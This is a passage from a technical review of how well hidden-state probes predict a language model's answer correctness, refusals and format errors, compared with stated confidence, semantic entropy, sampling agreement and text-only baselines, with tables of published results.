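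The tests on new datasets are fairer because neither method had labels from them. The probe still beat stated confidence for every model on the notable people and cities datasets, by 0.08 to 0.30. However, it had been trained on thousands of trivia results to predict success from the hidden states, while the models had no comparable training in stating their confidence.

A researcher can improve a model's stated confidence without retraining the model, by using labels to rescale the numbers. In the earlier example with 200 questions, the model was right on 54% of the questions for which it stated 90%, and on 10% of those for which it stated 50%. Its ECE was 0.36. Replacing 90% with 54% and 50% with 10% reduces the ECE to zero on those questions. The AUROC remains 0.58 because the order and the ties don't change.

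Correcting the model's stated confidence separately for each subject can change how questions are ranked. If the model states 90% for every question but gets 80% of history questions and 20% of music questions right, rescaling by subject ranks history questions above music questions. But all of that improvement comes from knowing the subject, so a text-only classifier could produce the same ranking without asking the model anything.

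## Agreement among sampled answers

Someone who sees only a model's text can also ask it the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. A model will usually repeat a fact it has stored, while its guesses tend to vary.

The usual procedure is to sample about ten answers at temperature 1, where the model picks each token according to its probability, then group the answers by meaning and measure how widely they spread across the groups. Matching exact strings would count "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" as three different answers. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a language model trained to judge whether one statement implies another, and groups two answers together if each implies the other.

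The spread is called semantic entropy. It uses the same formula as the entropy of first-token probabilities, $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, but here $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$.

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia ten times and answers Canberra seven times, Sydney twice and Melbourne once. These answers contribute 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23 to the entropy, for a total of 0.80 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Ten different answers would give the maximum, $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. *HalluScan* (2026) divides the entropy by this maximum, which gives 0.35 here.

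If a model is asked for the capital of Australia ten times and always gives the same answer, the entropy of its answers is 0, whether that answer is "Canberra" or "Sydney". Entropy therefore can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. Drawing more samples doesn't help, because they repeat the error.

### From majority votes to semantic entropy

The simplest score is the majority share, which is 0.7 in this example. It ignores how the other answers are divided. Splits of 7–3 and 7–1–1–1 have the same majority share, but their entropies are 0.61 and 0.94.

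Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency in 2022 as a way to choose a better answer by majority vote over sampled reasoning. It is still a standard way to do this. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) found that a plain majority vote beat one that weighted each answer by its probability when sampling at low temperature.

SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues introduced in 2023, checks one response against several others, for example by counting shared words or looking for contradictions. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy the same year. Neither method does well on every task. On the benchmark in *BEACON* (2026), approximations of SelfCheckGPT reached an AUROC of at most 0.579 and semantic entropy reached 0.595, while the best combination of 31 features, including semantic entropy, reached 0.825. On short factual questions, however, semantic entropy is often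 the strongest single predictor. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) adds token probabilities from the same samples, but errors the model makes consistently and confidently remain hard to detect.

### Why sampling is an unusual baseline

Sampling observes the behavior that a probe predicts, so a few samples give a direct estimate of how often a model refuses a prompt. If it refuses in three of ten samples, the estimated rate is 30%, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7/10}$, or about 14 percentage points. For correctness, the samples show how stable the model's answer is but not whether it is right.

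A probe that does worse than sampling may still detect real information in the hidden state, because sampling runs the rest of the computation and the probe does not. But a probe trained on correctness has labels that sampling lacks so, as in the comparison with stated confidence, it may do better just by learning which topics the model is bad at.

Test design can also determine which method scores higher. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), exact-match agreement had an AUROC of about 0.50 in 11 of 12 comparisons, far below the probes, partly because sampled answers rarely matched word for word. The researchers also paired every prompt with one true and one false answer. A score that measures only the model's uncertainty about the prompt is the same for both answers, so it cannot distinguish them. A probe on the prompt-final hidden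 state would fail for the same reason. The successful probes classified the answers supplied to the model, and the paper acknowledges that this design favors the probes.

### Predicting the entropy from a hidden state

Kossen and colleagues trained probes to predict semantic entropy without sampling answers to each new question. For each training question, they sampled ten answers, computed the entropy and labeled it high or low. They then fitted logistic regression to predict this label from the model's hidden states. Training requires no answer key because the labels come from the model's own answers.

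Training the probe still requires sampling. For short answers, the training set had 2,000 examples, which required 20,000 sampled answers. The sampling method would need the same number to handle 2,000 new questions, and beyond that point the probe takes much less compute.

Kossen and colleagues' probes distinguished high from low entropy with AUROCs of about 0.7 to 0.95 when applied to hidden states near the end of the answer. The scores were only slightly lower at the last prompt token, before the model had generated anything. Some of this success came from information in the question. BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, includes many yes-or-no questions, which allow few different answers and so tend to have low entropy. Kossen and colleagues think the probes scored very high for Llama-2-7B on that dataset because they detected this format.

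On familiar tasks, the entropy probes predicted wrong answers about as well as probes trained on correctness, with average AUROC differences between −0.020 and +0.028, depending on the model and answer length. On new tasks, the entropy probes were better by 0.022 to 0.105, possibly because the correctness probes had learned which subjects the model was good at in the training data. Sampling ten answers still beat both kinds of probe on new tasks. These comparisons used hidden states near the end of the answer, so the entropy probes' advantage on new tasks may not extend to the hidden state at the end of the prompt.

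An entropy probe's training labels also mark consistent errors as safe, because entropy is zero when all the sampled answers agree. But the probe may predict some uncertainty where the label is zero. In *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to predict the distribution of a model's sampled answers from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. They represented the answers as embeddings and measured how widely the embeddings spread. On TriviaQA, the network's predicted spread detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.708, compared with 0.699 for the actual spread of 32 samples.

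They suggest that smoothing helped. When a question's samples are identical, their spread is zero, but the network can still predict some risk if the question's hidden state resembles those of questions with varied answers. Semantic entropy used the same 32 samples much more effectively, with an AUROC of 0.804.

### Prompt-final probes against ten or more samples

In *The LLM Already Knows*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared a probe with agreement among ten sampled answers. They called a question easy if a model answered it correctly in three attempts, and hard otherwise. Their probe was a two-layer neural network that read the final-layer state at the end of the prompt. They trained it to estimate the quality of the answer, using hidden states from throughout the answer as well as the prompt. The table gives AUROCs for two models that accept both images and text.

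| Test questions | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, agreement | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, probe | InternVL3-8B, agreement | InternVL3-8B, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 0.810 | 0.942 | 0.560 | 0.912 |
| ScienceQA | 0.778 | 0.931 | 0.591 | 0.920 |
| MathVista | 0.787 | 0.861 | 0.598 | 0.861 |
| StrategyQA | 0.570 | 0.731 | 0.512 | 0.710 |
| GSM8K | 0.656 | 0.673 | 0.528 | 0.676 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.737 | 0.808 | 0.548 | 0.830 |

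The probe beat the agreement score in all 12 comparisons, even though the "hard" questions included those the model gets right only some of the time, which should have helped the agreement score. But agreement was a weak baseline for InternVL3-8B, where it identified only 10% to 24% of the hard questions, probably because the model gave the same answer nearly every time. Zhu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes repeated answers more likely than at the temperature of 1 that Kossen and colleagues used.

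The probe was also less reliable on new data. After training on StrategyQA, it scored 0.657 on CommonsenseQA, below the 0.737 that agreement achieved without any training. The agreement score is for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which is probably also the model used in the probe test. The probe transferred much better from ScienceQA to MMBench, with an AUROC of 0.890.

A better probe could change the comparison with sampling. Mrykhin and Malykh found that their Prompt Embedding Probes often did much better than ordinary linear probes, though they did not test sampling. Their method inserts a few trainable vectors among the prompt's token embeddings and trains them together with a linear classifier, leaving the model unchanged. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, this raised AUROC from 0.762 to 0.856 when the probe read the state after the answer. Prompt Embedding Probes that read the state before the answer beat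 ordinary probes that read it afterward in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset.

Training them for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA took about 85 minutes of GPU time, and using them generally requires a separate pass over the altered prompt. They also transferred poorly, scoring between 0.516 and 0.625 on a third dataset after training on the other two.

The most direct comparisons are between semantic entropy and ordinary probes on the hidden state at the prompt's last token. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, with ten samples per question. The self-distillation study tested seven models in the same size range, with 32 samples per question. Both studies sampled at temperature 1 but graded a separate answer generated at temperature 0.1. The table gives average AUROCs.

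| Test questions | Samples | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe | Entropy probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 0.826 | 0.801 | 0.745 |
| BioASQ | 10 | 0.760 | 0.721 | 0.723 |
| MedicalQA | 10 | 0.702 | 0.659 | 0.610 |
| TriviaQA | 32 | 0.804 | 0.771 | 0.759 |
| MMLU, open-ended | 32 | 0.663 | 0.679 | 0.628 |

Sampling did best in four of the five rows. The exception was MMLU, which requires more reasoning. Disagreement among answers may be a poorer guide to errors there. The results for 10 and 32 samples come from different sets of models and test questions, so they don't show how much the extra samples helped.

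The better method also varied by model. With ten samples, semantic entropy beat the correctness probe in eight of 12 combinations of model and dataset, lost in three and tied in one. For Ministral 8B on MedicalQA, semantic entropy scored 0.772 and the probe 0.569. For Qwen3 4B on TriviaQA, the probe scored 0.888 and semantic entropy 0.844. Each test set had only about 150 questions, so many of the smaller differences may be noise. The probes had about 700 training questions per dataset and might have improved with more.

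### When the model is consistently wrong

Qwen3 4B's sampled answers had zero entropy on many TriviaQA questions, and some of those answers were wrong. The correctness probe gave these questions a range of scores and often rated the wrong answers as riskier than the correct ones. Phillips and colleagues did not compare the probe with a text-only classifier, so it may have used the topic or another clue in the question.

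This matters when a system should answer only if its error rate is low. Suppose 100 questions have zero entropy and the model gets 15 of them wrong. The strictest entropy cutoff still accepts all 100, so the error rate is 15%. The system can't do better using entropy alone unless it answers nothing. A probe that ranks those 100 questions could reject the riskiest ones.

Phillips and colleagues combined the probe's score with semantic entropy. For Qwen3 4B on TriviaQA, the AUROC rose to 0.910. But averaged over the four models, the combination beat semantic entropy only on TriviaQA, by 0.013. It was worse by 0.016 on BioASQ and by 0.011 on MedicalQA. They had fitted the combination using the probe's predictions on the questions it was trained on, where it does better than on new questions, so the combination may have relied too heavily on the probe.

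### How many samples a probe is worth

These studies report correctness results for ten or 32 samples, so they don't show how many samples are needed to beat a probe. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, report this number for a different task, predicting the next number in a series. They trained small neural networks on Llama-2-7B's hidden states at the end of the prompt to predict the average of 100 sampled forecasts. They then compared both the networks' predictions and the average of $N$ new samples with the true next number.

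The expected squared error of the sample average is

$$E_N = E_\infty + \frac{v}{N}$$

where $E_\infty$ is the error that would remain with unlimited samples and $v$ is the average variance of the model's forecasts. The probe had a smaller error than the sample average until $N$ reached 20 to 25. Even 100 samples were only slightly better, with an error of 0.0555 compared with the probe's 0.0562. The probe had learned from many series, which probably averaged out much of the random variation in the sampled forecasts.

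This number does not apply to predicting correctness. Ten samples were enough to beat the average correctness probe on all three datasets that Phillips and colleagues tested. Extra samples reduce random error in an average, but they cannot help detect a wrong answer that the model gives consistently.

In those tests, sampling ten answers gave an average AUROC 0.025 to 0.043 higher than the correctness probe's. The extra computation may be acceptable for one-word answers. For reasoning that runs to 1,000 tokens per answer, ten samples mean generating 10,000 tokens, while the probe needs only a pass over the prompt. Grouping the answers adds more computation. Checking every pair in both directions takes 90 comparisons for ten answers and 992 for 32, although stopping once an answer fits a group usually avoids many of these.

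A probe can also help determine whether to sample more than one answer. Yoon, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Pre-Sampling Barrier*, trained a linear probe on neuron activations at the last prompt token to distinguish easy from hard math problems. If the probe classifies a problem as easy, the model answers once. Otherwise, it keeps sampling until enough answers agree. For Gemma3-4B on 500 MATH problems, this reduced the average number of samples from 40 to 5.2, while accuracy rose from 67.6% to 70.0%. Much of the reduction came from stopping once the answers agreed, since an existing method that does this without a probe needed 10.6 samples. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, the probe-based method still needed 18.8 samples, and accuracy fell from 13.3% to 10.0%, a difference of one problem out of 30.

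The probe's training labels were MATH's published difficulty levels, not the model's own successes and failures. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that word frequencies predict human difficulty ratings almost as well as hidden states do, so a text-only classifier might save nearly as many samples as the probe.

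## Predicting refusals and other behavior from the prompt

Most of the comparisons so far test how well methods predict whether an answer will be correct. In a November 2026 study, Kazei predicted both correctness and refusal on the same questions with the same baselines.

### Separating recent questions from unknown ones

A model has little information about events after its knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends. If a test mixes easy questions about earlier events with questions about later ones, a probe can predict correctness just by detecting a recent year.

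To break this link, Kazei's question set, ConfabQA, includes obscure questions about earlier events. For example, when asked who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony, Qwen3-1.7B confidently named another actor, although the correct answer, Rod Steiger, was probably in its training data. The table shows how Qwen did on the 784 questions, which cover science, history, culture and cinema.

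| Category | Questions | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known, before the cutoff | 143 | 89 | 0 | 54 |
| Obscure, before the cutoff | 153 | 51 | 0 | 102 |
| After the cutoff | 488 | 95 | 147 | 246 |

Qwen answered 47% of the earlier questions correctly, so knowing that a question is about an earlier event is little help in predicting whether Qwen will get it right. But Qwen refused only questions about later events, so a recent year still helps to predict refusals. Kazei therefore also compared refusals with wrong answers among the later questions alone.

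The categories are imperfect. Going by their listed dates, 107 of the 488 later questions concern events before the cutoff. Qwen answered 42% of the later science questions correctly and 29% of the earlier ones, apparently because it had learned some recent facts about companies such as OpenAI and SpaceX.

Kazei trained a linear probe on each of 29 layers and compared the best probe with the strongest of four baselines. The first baseline uses TF-IDF word counts, the second uses hand-made text features, and the third adds the subject area to those features. The fourth uses all of these features plus the question's category, which reflects a person's judgment of difficulty.

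### Correctness and refusal under the same baselines

The table gives accuracies for three models. "Refusal" means distinguishing refusals from wrong answers. The share recovered by text is zero when text is only as accurate as always guessing the more common outcome.

| Model | Outcome | Always guessing | Best baseline | Probe | Margin in points | Share recovered by text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
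| Qwen3-1.7B | Correctness | 70.0% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 2.4 | 81% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Correctness | 68.1% | 88.0% | 89.7% | 1.7 | 92% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Correctness | 69.4% | 91.8% | 94.3% | 2.4 | 90% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Refusal | 73.2% | 82.0% | 89.4% | 7.4 | 54% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Refusal | 53.6% | 67.6% | 83.9% | 16.3 | 46% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Refusal | 91.9% | 93.6% | 95.8% | 2.2 | 44% |

For Qwen, the correctness probe beat the best baseline by 3.0 points on questions about earlier events but trailed it by 2.5 points on the obscure ones. The refusal probe's lead over the best baseline rose to 9.6 points on the later questions. Across all refusals and wrong answers, Qwen's refusal probe had an AUROC of 0.944. It correctly classified 122 of the 147 refusals and misclassified 33 of the 402 wrong answers as refusals.

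The probe's margin in predicting Llama's refusals is small enough to be noise, but there was also little room for improvement. Llama refused 97.5% of the later questions that it didn't answer correctly, so always guessing "refusal" was 91.9% accurate. The probe made about a third fewer errors than the best baseline, compared with 41% fewer for Qwen and half as many for Gemma.

Part of the contrast between correctness and refusal comes from the baselines, because the human difficulty category helped predict correctness but not Qwen's refusals. Against baselines that use only the question's wording, Qwen's correctness margin was 5.1 points, much closer to the refusal margin of 7.4.

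The contrast also depends on which model grades the answers. Qwen graded its own answers for the main results. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could search the web, then regraded all 784, and its labels matched Qwen's on 87%. With Gemini's labels, the refusal probe's margin over TF-IDF fell from 7.7 to 3.9 points, while the correctness probe's rose from 6.0 to 9.8. Kazei points out that both margins stayed positive, but their order reversed.

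The two graders, Qwen and Gemini, often disagreed about what counts as a refusal. Of the 147 replies Qwen graded as refusals, Gemini graded 38 as wrong answers. When asked who was Treasury Secretary in January 2025, Qwen replied, "As of January 2025, there is no Secretary of the Treasury", and graded this as a refusal. When asked about Ridley Scott's 2024 sequel to *Gladiator*, Qwen replied that there was no such film, and graded this as wrong. Both replies falsely deny that something exists, but only the first begins with "As of". If Qwen treated that phrase as a sign of refusal when grading, some of the probe's success may come from the grading.

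### Llama's large margin on PopQA

Hidden states added much more to predictions of correctness when Kazei tested Llama 3.2 3B on PopQA and TriviaQA. Kazei drew 30 subsamples with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers and refitted every probe and baseline on each. The table gives the average margin over the strongest baseline, in percentage points, with the lowest and highest of the 30 results.

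| Model | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.9 (20.6 to 29.0) | 21.3 (19.5 to 22.9) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.4 (2.1 to 6.5) | 9.6 (5.1 to 13.8) |

Model size doesn't seem to explain the gap, since Qwen3-4B's margin on PopQA was only 5.8 points. Kazei suggests that Llama's later training caused the gap. Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse questions that it would otherwise answer confidently and incorrectly, and the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such step. The models differ in many other ways, so this remains a guess.

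Refusals explain a small part of Llama's margin. Llama refused 62.9% of the PopQA questions, compared with 1.7% for Qwen. Refusals count as incorrect, so a probe could do well on Llama just by predicting them. With refusals removed, Llama's margin fell to 20.8 points on PopQA and 17.7 on TriviaQA.

On PopQA, the probes still beat the text baselines by more for Llama than for Qwen, mostly because Llama's text baseline is lower. With refusals removed, the probes were 82.4% accurate for Llama and 79.2% for Qwen, a difference of 3.2 points. The best text baselines were 61.6% accurate for Llama and 75.9% for Qwen, a difference of 14.3 points. Kazei argues that Llama's lower baseline doesn't explain the gap between the models, but by this arithmetic the baseline accounts for about four fifths of that gap.

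Llama's text baseline may have done worse because it had less training data, with 204 questions in each subsample compared with 710 for Qwen. A classifier based on word counts needs many examples, whereas the probe can learn from fewer because it first compresses each hidden state to 16 numbers. On TriviaQA, the probe did 4.8 points better for Llama than for Qwen, while the text baseline did 3.5 points worse, so Llama's hidden states probably make correctness easier to predict. But the 24.9-point figure may overstate how much they add beyond what a well-trained text classifier could do.

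Llama's correctness probe also transferred well between datasets. On average, it kept 81% of its margin over always guessing the more common outcome, while the Qwen and Gemma probes did worse than that baseline. However, these tests counted refusals as failures, and most of Llama's failures on ConfabQA and PopQA were refusals, so a probe that detected only upcoming refusals could have transferred well between those two datasets.

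### Small margins and resampling

Kazei warns against trusting margins of about one point. Because the probe's score comes from the best of 29 layers, its margin averaged 0.6 points even with shuffled labels, and exceeded 1.3 in one case out of 20. On balanced ConfabQA subsamples, the probe's margin in predicting whether Llama answers correctly was 0.9 points, so it is no evidence that Llama's hidden states add anything there.

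The ranges from the 30 subsamples are not confidence intervals, because the subsamples share many of the same questions. On PopQA, Llama gave only 131 correct answers, and every subsample included all of them. The range shows how much the result depends on which incorrect answers are included, but not how much it would change with a new set of questions.

This affected Llama's result on ConfabQA's obscure questions. The average margin was 12.3 points, and the range, 2.7 to 23.7, was entirely above zero. But when Kazei resampled individual questions, using a fixed layer and the TF-IDF baseline, the interval was −3.3 to 11.8, which includes zero.

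An automated check found 63 groups of near-duplicate questions, some of which may be split between training and test folds. Kazei expects that a better text classifier could beat the four baselines, which would shrink the probes' margin in every comparison.

### The refusal probe reads the word "As"

To find out what Qwen's refusal probe had learned, Kazei passed the probe's weights through the model's output layer as if they were a hidden state. This shows which tokens become more likely as the hidden state moves toward refusal. The ten highest-scoring tokens were all forms of "as" in English or Chinese, followed by "there". Nearly all of Qwen's refusals begin with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", so the probe mostly detects the word the model is about to write.

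Kazei then added a large vector in the refusal direction to the hidden state. This made 29 of 30 wrong answers open with a refusal word, but only nine became refusals. In the rest, the model wrote an opening such as "As of 2024" and then answered. Forcing the model to begin with "As", without changing its hidden state, turned 11 of the 30 into refusals. The probe's direction therefore seems to influence refusal mainly through the first word.

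If the probe mostly detects the first word of the model's response, the total first-token probability of common refusal openings might predict refusal just as well. Kazei did not test this baseline, so the 7.4-point margin shows only that the probe outperforms a predictor based on the question's text.

Some of Kazei's other results suggest that such a baseline would beat the probe. Before any change to the hidden state, all 30 refusals in one sample opened with a word on Kazei's list of refusal openings, and so did three of 30 wrong answers to later questions. A rule that predicts refusal whenever the most likely first token is on the list would therefore be about 94% accurate on the later questions, compared with 87.0% for the probe.

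That estimate comes from only 60 answers, and Kazei chose the list after seeing which words the probe favored. But it is probably roughly right. In a separate test, 13% of 201 wrong answers opened with a listed word after a very small push toward refusal, so the rate without a push was probably no higher. If the rate were 13% and every refusal opened with a listed word, the rule would still be about 92% accurate.

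Mathematically, a classifier that receives the full first-token distribution could also match Qwen's refusal probe. The probe works best on the final layer, and in principle a weighted sum of the logits can reproduce any linear probe on that layer's state.

The same rule would work less well for the other two models. Only 53% of a sample of Gemma's refusals opened with a listed word, compared with 13% of its wrong answers, so the rule would be about 70% accurate, compared with 83.9% for the probe. Gemma also begins refusals with words such as "Regret" and "Alas", so a classifier trained on all first-token probabilities might recognize more refusals. Gemma's probe works best at layer 19 of 26, so it may also use information that doesn't reach the output layer in the same form.

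For Llama, all 15 refusals and all 12 wrong answers in the sample began like refusals. Some wrong answers start with "I'm not aware of" but then give an answer, so the first word alone can't separate them from real refusals. The first word may work better for harmful requests, where *SDialog* found that Llama-3 8B Instruct strongly favors "I" as its first token.

### Early warnings of refusals, jailbreaks and format errors

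Ashok and May used probes to predict several kinds of behavior in advance. They used validation prompts to find the lowest confidence level above which at least 90% of a probe's predictions were right. For new prompts, the probe made a prediction only if its confidence was above that level. Otherwise, the model generated its answer as usual.

The main result is how many prompts the probe can handle at about 90% accuracy, since the researchers chose that accuracy as their target.

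| Behavior predicted | Prompts | Share with a confident prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Declining to answer | KnownUnknown, some questions unanswerable | Over 15% |
| Declining to answer | SelfAware, some questions unanswerable | Over 44% |
| Refusing a request | WildJailbreak, harmful and harmless requests | Over 83% |
| Breaking a required JSON format | Three question-answering datasets | Over 8% on two, none on the third |
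| Giving a low-confidence answer | The same three datasets | About 4% |

The predictions were over 90% accurate for refusals and at least 84% accurate for errors in JSON, a structured text format in which the model had to fill in specified fields. JSON errors were harder to predict than whether the model would write exactly three bullet points.

Ashok and May compared their probes with chance and with letting the model generate its full answer, but not with a text-only classifier or a first-token score. If one behavior occurred at least 90% of the time, a rule that always predicted it would meet the 90% target and cover every prompt.

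A text-only classifier might do especially well on WildJailbreak. The researchers told the model to refuse harmful requests and comply with harmless ones, so when the model follows this instruction, a classifier can predict its behavior just by recognizing harmful requests. This can still be difficult if harmless prompts contain alarming words, as in Tsatsos's tests on XSTest.

In the later conference version, Ashok and May report that an early-warning system built on their probes reduced jailbreaking by 91%. Jailbreaking means getting a model to comply with a harmful request despite its safety training. The result suggests the warnings are useful, but a filter that reads only the prompt could also stop many of these attempts. Showing that hidden states are necessary would require comparing the probes with such a filter trained on the same examples.

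### Decisions made before and after reasoning

Kazei argues that refusal is easier to predict than correctness because the model's own computation determines whether it refuses. The hidden state is part of that computation, so it must contain some sign of the outcome, whereas the model need not represent whether its answer is correct.

This is plausible for refusals that begin with the first word, but not for everything a model does. Some behavior may be determined only hundreds of words into the answer. A simple probe may be unable to detect it at the end of the prompt, because the model hasn't yet done most of the computation that leads to it.

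*Why2Speak*, from August 2026, provides a good test. Qwen3-8B read part of a conversation among several people and decided whether to join in or stay silent. The probe had to predict the model's decision, whether or not it was the right one. In one version the model reasoned before deciding, and in the other a fine-tuned model decided immediately by writing one of two symbols.

| Model version | Position of the probe | Probe AUROC | TF-IDF AUROC |
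|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons first | Before the reasoning | 0.664 | 0.631 |
| Reasons first | After the reasoning | 0.976 | 0.631 |
| Decides immediately | End of the prompt | 0.997 | 0.621 |

When the model reasoned first, the probe at the end of the prompt beat TF-IDF by 0.033, less than the variation between test splits. The probe's score stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 until at least three quarters of the way through the reasoning, then rose sharply by the end. So a probe can't necessarily predict a decision from the prompt just because the model makes that decision.

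For the model that decides immediately, the first token is the decision. If the model writes whichever symbol is more probable, comparing the two probabilities predicts its choice perfectly. The near-perfect score for this model is therefore not evidence of an advantage over first-token probabilities.

These results come from short, reconstructed conversations, and the test that followed the decision through the reasoning used 196 examples. On complete conversations, *Why2Speak* found that a modest signal beyond the text was present before the model reasoned, but the decision was still much easier to predict afterward. A probe trained on the short conversations did little better than chance on the complete ones.

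The timing of a decision may also help explain Ashok and May's results. A model often begins a refusal in its first few words, while it can break a JSON format at any point in its answer. But Ashok and May also predicted some refusals before the model had reasoned its way to declining. Some unanswerable questions are easy to recognize, so the model may decide early to decline, or the probe may just detect the kind of question.

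Kazei's experiments show one difference between refusal and correctness, which is that pushing a model's hidden state can make it start a refusal but can't supply a fact it hasn't learned. Pushing Qwen's hidden state along the direction found by the correctness probe turned 17% of a sample of wrong answers into correct ones, whether the push was toward "correct" or toward "wrong". Most of these changes involved the same few questions, where Qwen was already close to the right answer.

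Correctness isn't always harder to predict than refusal. Llama's hidden states added 24.9 points for correctness and 18.4 for refusal on PopQA, and 21.3 for correctness and 25.4 for refusal on TriviaQA. Hidden states may show whether a model recognizes the person or place in a question, which affects both whether it refuses and whether it answers correctly.

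## What hidden states add to several baselines combined

Most of the comparisons so far test a probe against one baseline at a time. A probe can beat each baseline separately and still add nothing to all of them combined, because together they may already provide the information the probe does.

A probe can outperform each of two baselines and still add nothing to the two combined. Suppose a model answers 400 questions. Half are on familiar topics, and the first-token probability is high for half of the familiar questions and half of the unfamiliar ones. The model gets 90% right when the topic is familiar and the probability is high, 50% when only one of these conditions holds, and 10% when neither does. Either condition alone predicts whether an answer is right with an AUROC of 0.70. A probe whose score equals the number of conditions that hold has an AUROC of 0.80, but counting the conditions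 directly, without the probe, also gives 0.80.

Conversely, a probe can predict less accurately than a baseline and still be worth adding to it. Suppose a baseline splits 400 questions into two equal groups, and the model answers 80% of the first group and 20% of the second correctly. The baseline's AUROC is 0.80. A probe detects a weak clue that is present in half of each group. In the first group, the model answers 90% of the questions with the clue correctly and 70% of those without it. In the second group, the rates are 30% and 10%. The probe's AUROC is 0.60 alone and 0.85 when combined with the baseline.

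The conditional gain measures this added value. If $S$ is a predictor that combines all the other sources and $S+H$ is the same predictor with hidden states added, then

$$\Delta_H = \text{AUROC}(S+H) - \text{AUROC}(S)$$

Hidden states add nothing to the combined baselines in the first example, even though the probe beats the strongest single baseline by 0.10. They add 0.05 in the second, where the probe trails the strongest single baseline by 0.20. Kazei reports margins over the best of four baselines, so the gain over all four combined could be larger or smaller than those margins.

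Hewitt and colleagues proposed this kind of comparison for grammar probes. They trained one probe on a baseline of the word's embedding before any context, and another on that embedding joined to the hidden state. When they scored the hidden state alone and subtracted the baseline's score, the upper layer of the language model ELMo seemed to supply 0.04 bits less information about parts of speech than the layer below. With the joined probe, the difference was only 0.02 bits. In medicine, *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* likewise explains that a new marker should be judged by comparing the old markers with the old and new ones together, not with the new one alone.

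### Stacking five kinds of information

In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li and colleagues measured the conditional gain for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two cybersecurity tasks. One was multiple choice. In the other, which was open-ended, the model read a description of an attack technique or software weakness and had to produce its catalog identifier. The baseline had five blocks of information.

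| Block | Open-ended identifiers | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Answer identity | Identifiers in the response | Letter chosen |
| Surface form | Length, format, number and position of identifiers | Option lengths and shared words |
| Text | Full response | Text of the chosen option |
| Generation and sampling signals | Token probabilities, agreement among samples, stated confidence | Probabilities of the four letters, agreement among samples |
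| Prompt | Prompt text and type of task | Question and all the options |

Combining all the features in one classifier is risky when one source has thousands of features and another has six. Kirin at first compressed 24,576 hidden-state numbers together with a handful of simple features. The simple features kept about 0.01% of the weight, and the combined probe scored the same as a probe on the hidden states alone. Kirin fixed this by compressing only the hidden states and then adding the simple features.

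Li and colleagues used stacking, which reduces each block to one score before combining them. They set aside a fifth of the data for testing and divided the rest into three parts. For each block, they trained a logistic regression on two parts and scored the third, rotating until every training example had five scores from classifiers that had not seen it. A second-level logistic regression then learned how to weigh the five scores:

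$$s = c_0 + c_1 s_1 + c_2 s_2 + c_3 s_3 + c_4 s_4 + c_5 s_5$$

They then retrained the block classifiers on all the training data, scored the test examples and combined those scores with the learned weights. To measure the gain from hidden states, they repeated the second level with one more column, $s_H$, the score from a hidden-state probe.

The held-out scores are essential. A text classifier with tens of thousands of word features may fit its own training examples almost perfectly, and the second level would then give it too much weight. Phillips and colleagues may have had this problem when they combined a probe with semantic entropy.

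Li and colleagues' probe used the hidden state at the answer letter in the multiple-choice task and the average of the hidden states over the identifier's tokens in the open-ended task. Their method can also be used to test probes on the prompt-final hidden state, but they did not test any.

### Gains near the ceiling

Hidden states improved the prediction of errors in every case. The last column of the table rescales each gain to account for the baseline's strength.

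| Model | Task | Combined baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Conditional gain (95% interval) | Equivalent independent clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Identifiers | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 (0.0006 to 0.0028) | 0.70 |
| Llama | Identifiers | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 (0.0014 to 0.0075) | 0.69 |
| Qwen | Multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 (0.0189 to 0.0389) | 0.68 |
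| Llama | Multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 (0.0447 to 0.0751) | 0.71 |
| Llama | Multiple choice, full response in the baseline | 0.7689 | 0.7916 | 0.8075 | 0.0387 (0.0264 to 0.0515) | 0.68 |

On identifiers, the probe did well alone but added almost nothing to the combined baselines. Li and colleagues counted a response as an error if it contained an identifier missing from the catalog, so a real identifier for the wrong technique did not count as an error. Whether an identifier is in the catalog depends only on the identifier, and more than 93% of those in the test responses had also appeared in training, so a classifier could memorize many of the invented ones. For Qwen, predicting errors from the identifiers alone gave an AUROC of 0.983. The full baseline scored 0.989, so even a perfect predictor could have added only 0.011.

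The two tasks look much more alike after allowing for this ceiling. Applied in reverse, the earlier formula for combining independent clues gives the AUROC that a separate clue would need to produce each gain, which is between 0.68 and 0.71 in all five rows. The formula assumes normally distributed scores, which is doubtful for identifiers, but the results suggest that the hidden states added about as much new information on both tasks.

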